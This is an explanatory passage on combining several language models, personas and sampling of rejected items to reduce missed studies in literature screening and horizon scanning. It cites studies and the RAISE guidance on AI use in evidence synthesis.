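"Include if any model includes" suits triage better than a majority vote because it keeps the goat paper if even one model flags it, whereas in a majority vote two models that missed the paper would outvote the one that flagged it. Correlated errors remove much of the benefit of either rule. On hard articles, the first rule misses nine times as many as it would if errors were independent, though still fewer than a majority vote. It also produces more false alarms, which a person has to read or a second stage has to rank.

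Zabaleta and Lin compared voting rules using 22 open models and measured performance with F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. The best single model scored 0.786 when screening titles and abstracts. Requiring three votes from the five best combinations of model and prompt scored 0.808. To raise recall, Zabaleta and Lin also accepted papers that got four votes from a second group of ten chosen for high recall. This combined rule found every relevant paper in the test, but only 27.5% of the papers it accepted were relevant. The same rule later missed an estimated 147 papers.

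Voting didn't help at the full-text stage, where the best single model, Llama 3.3 70B, already found every relevant paper. In another test with randomly chosen groups of models, majority votes averaged 0.926, compared with 0.877 for the best single model in each group. An ensemble may therefore be more useful to an agency that doesn't know which model is best for its documents.

Godhwani and Benrimoh tested pairs of models on two psychiatric reviews. One model screened each abstract, and a second then judged it after seeing the first one's decision, which probably made their errors more alike. These are the results for Grok 4 Fast followed by GPT-5 nano:

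| | Review 1: found, of 63 | Review 2: found, of 71 | Review 2: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4 Fast alone | 58 | 31 | 159 |
| Accept if either accepts | 63 | 31 | 396 |
| Accept if both accept | 60 | 22 | 80 |

In the first review, accepting papers that either model selected recovered every relevant study. In the second, it added 237 false alarms and found no more relevant studies than Grok alone. Small differences in these results mean little, because the models' answers must have changed between tests. If the answers had stayed the same, a pair that had to agree could not have found 60 studies when Grok alone found 58, and GPT-5 mini could not have found 57 studies alone in the second review but only 39 when paired with Grok under the either-model rule.

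GPT-5 mini and Grok both missed the same 30 of the 55 studies behind paywalls, but only two of the 16 that were free to read. Godhwani and Benrimoh suspect that the models had seen more of the free papers during training, although many of the missed studies were also old and had short abstracts. If they are right, adding another model trained on much the same public text would not help much. New preprints would be at the same disadvantage, because no model has seen them in training.

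Cost is not the main obstacle to using several models, since screening 7,741 abstracts with Grok and GPT-5 nano cost about $5.50. Godhwani and Benrimoh recommend that a person screen every abstract, with the models as a second screener, and that any paper the person includes be kept even if the models reject it. This takes half the human work of having two people screen everything, but many scanning agencies adopted agents because their staff couldn't screen everything even once.

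### One model in several roles

An agency with only one model could tell it to judge each article first as a vet, then as a hospital doctor. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, using six older models, including GPT-4o, and two collections of search results. The five kinds of role included an expert in the subject, a checker of evidence, and a deliberately unrelated person, such as a nightclub interior designer for a question about state testing in schools.

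Models given a role mostly made judgements close to those from an ordinary prompt. Where their judgements changed, agreement with human judges didn't consistently improve. GPT-4o's average agreement with people fell in every role. The smallest Llama model's judgements changed more than most, largely for the worse. In one collection, no role brought it closer to the human judges on more than 9% of queries.

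The models read summaries of about 80 tokens, or roughly 60 words, instead of the full documents. This made the comparison fair but limited what assigning a role could add. A model told to think like a vet can't identify the farm workers if the summary leaves them out.

In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models high or low levels of five personality traits. Low agreeableness was the setting that most consistently brought models closest to human labels. On one collection, it raised DeepSeek-V3's agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, from 0.275 to 0.308. The researchers then trained a classifier on the relevance scores and stated confidence from ten personalities and the ordinary prompt, and it matched human labels better than the best single personality did. The personalities' outputs therefore contained some complementary information,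 but the classifier had to be trained on human labels for a tenth of the data, which may explain some of its advantage.

Neither study measured whether different roles find different relevant documents, as a group of scanners needs them to. Roles are easy enough to try, but an agency shouldn't count five roles as five independent readers.

### Other sources, languages and questions

Adding models cannot recover an item that no agent retrieved. If a search finds half the relevant documents and screening keeps 70% of those, the process finds 35%, and perfect screening would raise that only to 50%. Agencies that share an index or search only in English need to search other sources and languages. The evidence for this remedy comes mainly from the source audits described earlier, which measured how much results overlap, not how many important events a second source recovers.

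The student feedback review searched five sources, then followed references backwards and forwards from the papers it had found, in three rounds. Its models checked each abstract against six questions and kept it if any answer was yes. An agency could likewise ask separately about unexplained animal deaths, illness among farm workers, and unusual sales of veterinary drugs. The goat paper might fail the question "Is this a threat to people?" but pass the one about animal deaths.

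In the same review, the team wanted to read 1,484 records in full. Of these, 602 had no abstract, so the team kept or dropped them according to whether papers linked to them by citation were relevant. The team could not obtain the full text of 527 records, more than a third of the total. Library subscriptions or letters to the papers' authors might have recovered the missing texts, but using different models would not have.

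Watching more sources brings more duplicates and false alarms, and some sources charge fees. Ten agencies could limit the extra work and fees by all watching a common core of sources and each adding two or three that no other agency covers. One agency might then spend an hour a week on a regional preprint server, instead of all ten spending an hour each.

### Time reserved for people and random reading

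Reading rejected articles at random lets organisations look for a shared blind spot without guessing where it is, as they must when choosing sources and questions. Suppose the agents at all ten agencies reject the same 950 articles on the made-up morning, including five relevant ones. Someone at one agency who reads 50 of the rejects at random, which takes about 25 minutes, has a 5% chance of reading any particular relevant article. If someone at each of the ten agencies does this, the chance that at least one of them reads it is 42%. If the agencies divide the pile so that nobody reads the same articles, the chance rises to 53%.

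These figures hold only if readers recognise what they find, and they depend on the number of rejected articles. The same effort would cover only 1% of 50,000 rejects. Random reading is therefore better for measuring a large blind spot than for catching one particular outbreak. It also gives suppliers ratings of rejected articles, which ordinary staff feedback lacks. Retraining on those ratings could correct some of the agent's mistakes instead of reinforcing them.

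Checking documents cannot reveal an event that nobody has written about. Organisations should therefore spend some of the reserved time on the calls and visits described in the previous section, although no study has tested how much these reduce joint misses across real agencies.

### Pooling findings and rejects

Organisations that share their findings can alert one another to items that at least one of them noticed. If they also share what they rejected, they can look for items that all of them missed. Organisations have rarely recorded the weak signals they filter out, but an agent can automatically log every document it rejects and the reason for rejecting it.

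Once the agencies combine their logs, they could first look at articles that one agent accepted and the other nine rejected. Most will be false alarms, but some may be signals that only one agency could recognise. Articles that all ten agents rejected show no disagreement, so the agencies would need to sample those at random. If each agency read a different 1,500 articles from a common pile of 50,000 and found nothing relevant, the limit on joint misses would fall from about 100 to about eight, without any agency doing extra work.

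Pooling logs reveals what each agency is looking for, which a company would not want rivals to know and a health ministry may have to keep confidential. Agencies also have different duties, so an article that one was right to reject may be important to another. As with findings, each agency should record its own judgement before it sees the others', so that sharing doesn't make them more alike.

### Who pays for variety?

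The main obstacle may be that an agency pays for variety while others get most of the benefit. Suppose a subscription to a second index costs £30,000 a year and leads to warnings worth £10,000 to each of ten agencies. The warnings are worth £100,000 in total, but no agency would buy the subscription for itself. If the agencies split the cost, each pays £3,000 and gains £7,000 overall. But an agency that refuses to pay and still receives the warnings gains the full £10,000, so voluntary arrangements may collapse.

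For public agencies, an obvious funder is a body that already serves the whole group, such as a national government or WHO. It could fund one agency to run a different model, rotate neglected languages among the agencies, or require each agency to read a share of the items the agents rejected in return for access to a shared platform. Companies are harder to organise because a firm may profit from keeping its findings to itself. They might still pool old rejected items that no longer have commercial value, which would show them where their agents had failed.

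Someone also has to insist on the checks. In the US lawsuits, an opposing party wanted the missing documents and could ask a judge to order better sampling. Horizon scanning usually has no opposing party, since the people who would benefit from an early warning don't know when an agency has missed one. A funder could take on that role by asking the agency to estimate how much it missed, along with listing what it found.

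### What the RAISE guidance allows

Reviewers of research already have guidance on when to rely on AI. People from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and a group that works on automating reviews began Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), and slides from the National Academies say that more than 30 others later joined them as authors. The 2026 version, parts of which Cochrane reproduces, sorts uses of AI into five categories:

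| Category | What a review team may do with the output |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, allowing for known limitations and biases |
| Human verification required | Use it after a person has checked it, usually in full |
| Requires validation within the review | Use it if the team has tested the tool on that review and found it good enough |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat it as a starting point, or add it to established methods without replacing them |
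| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on it |

RAISE rates search agents such as Undermind and Elicit as acceptable for early exploration of a literature, but says they should not be part of formal evidence retrieval, the search a review relies on to find all the relevant studies. It cautions that the results depend heavily on which sources the agent can reach and that a person needs to guide the agent at each stage. A person also needs to verify questions suggested by a chatbot, because the questions may be incomplete or biased.

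In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, Flemyng, who co-wrote the RAISE guidance, says there isn't enough evidence for a blanket rollout of any of these tools and that teams need to validate them in each review. A critic quoted in the article complains that the guidance tells people what to do but not how. Its categories also apply to tasks and types of tool, so a hundred teams could follow them while using the same search agent and missing the same studies.

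RAISE's distinction also applies well to horizon scanning, although RAISE was not written for it. An agency can use an agent to find leads, because a person can check each one and a lead can be useful even if the search was incomplete. A statement that there was no unusual animal disease this week depends on the search having missed nothing, so it needs the same caution as formal retrieval. Before making such a statement, the agency should at least check a sample of the items its agent rejected and search some sources the agent does not use.
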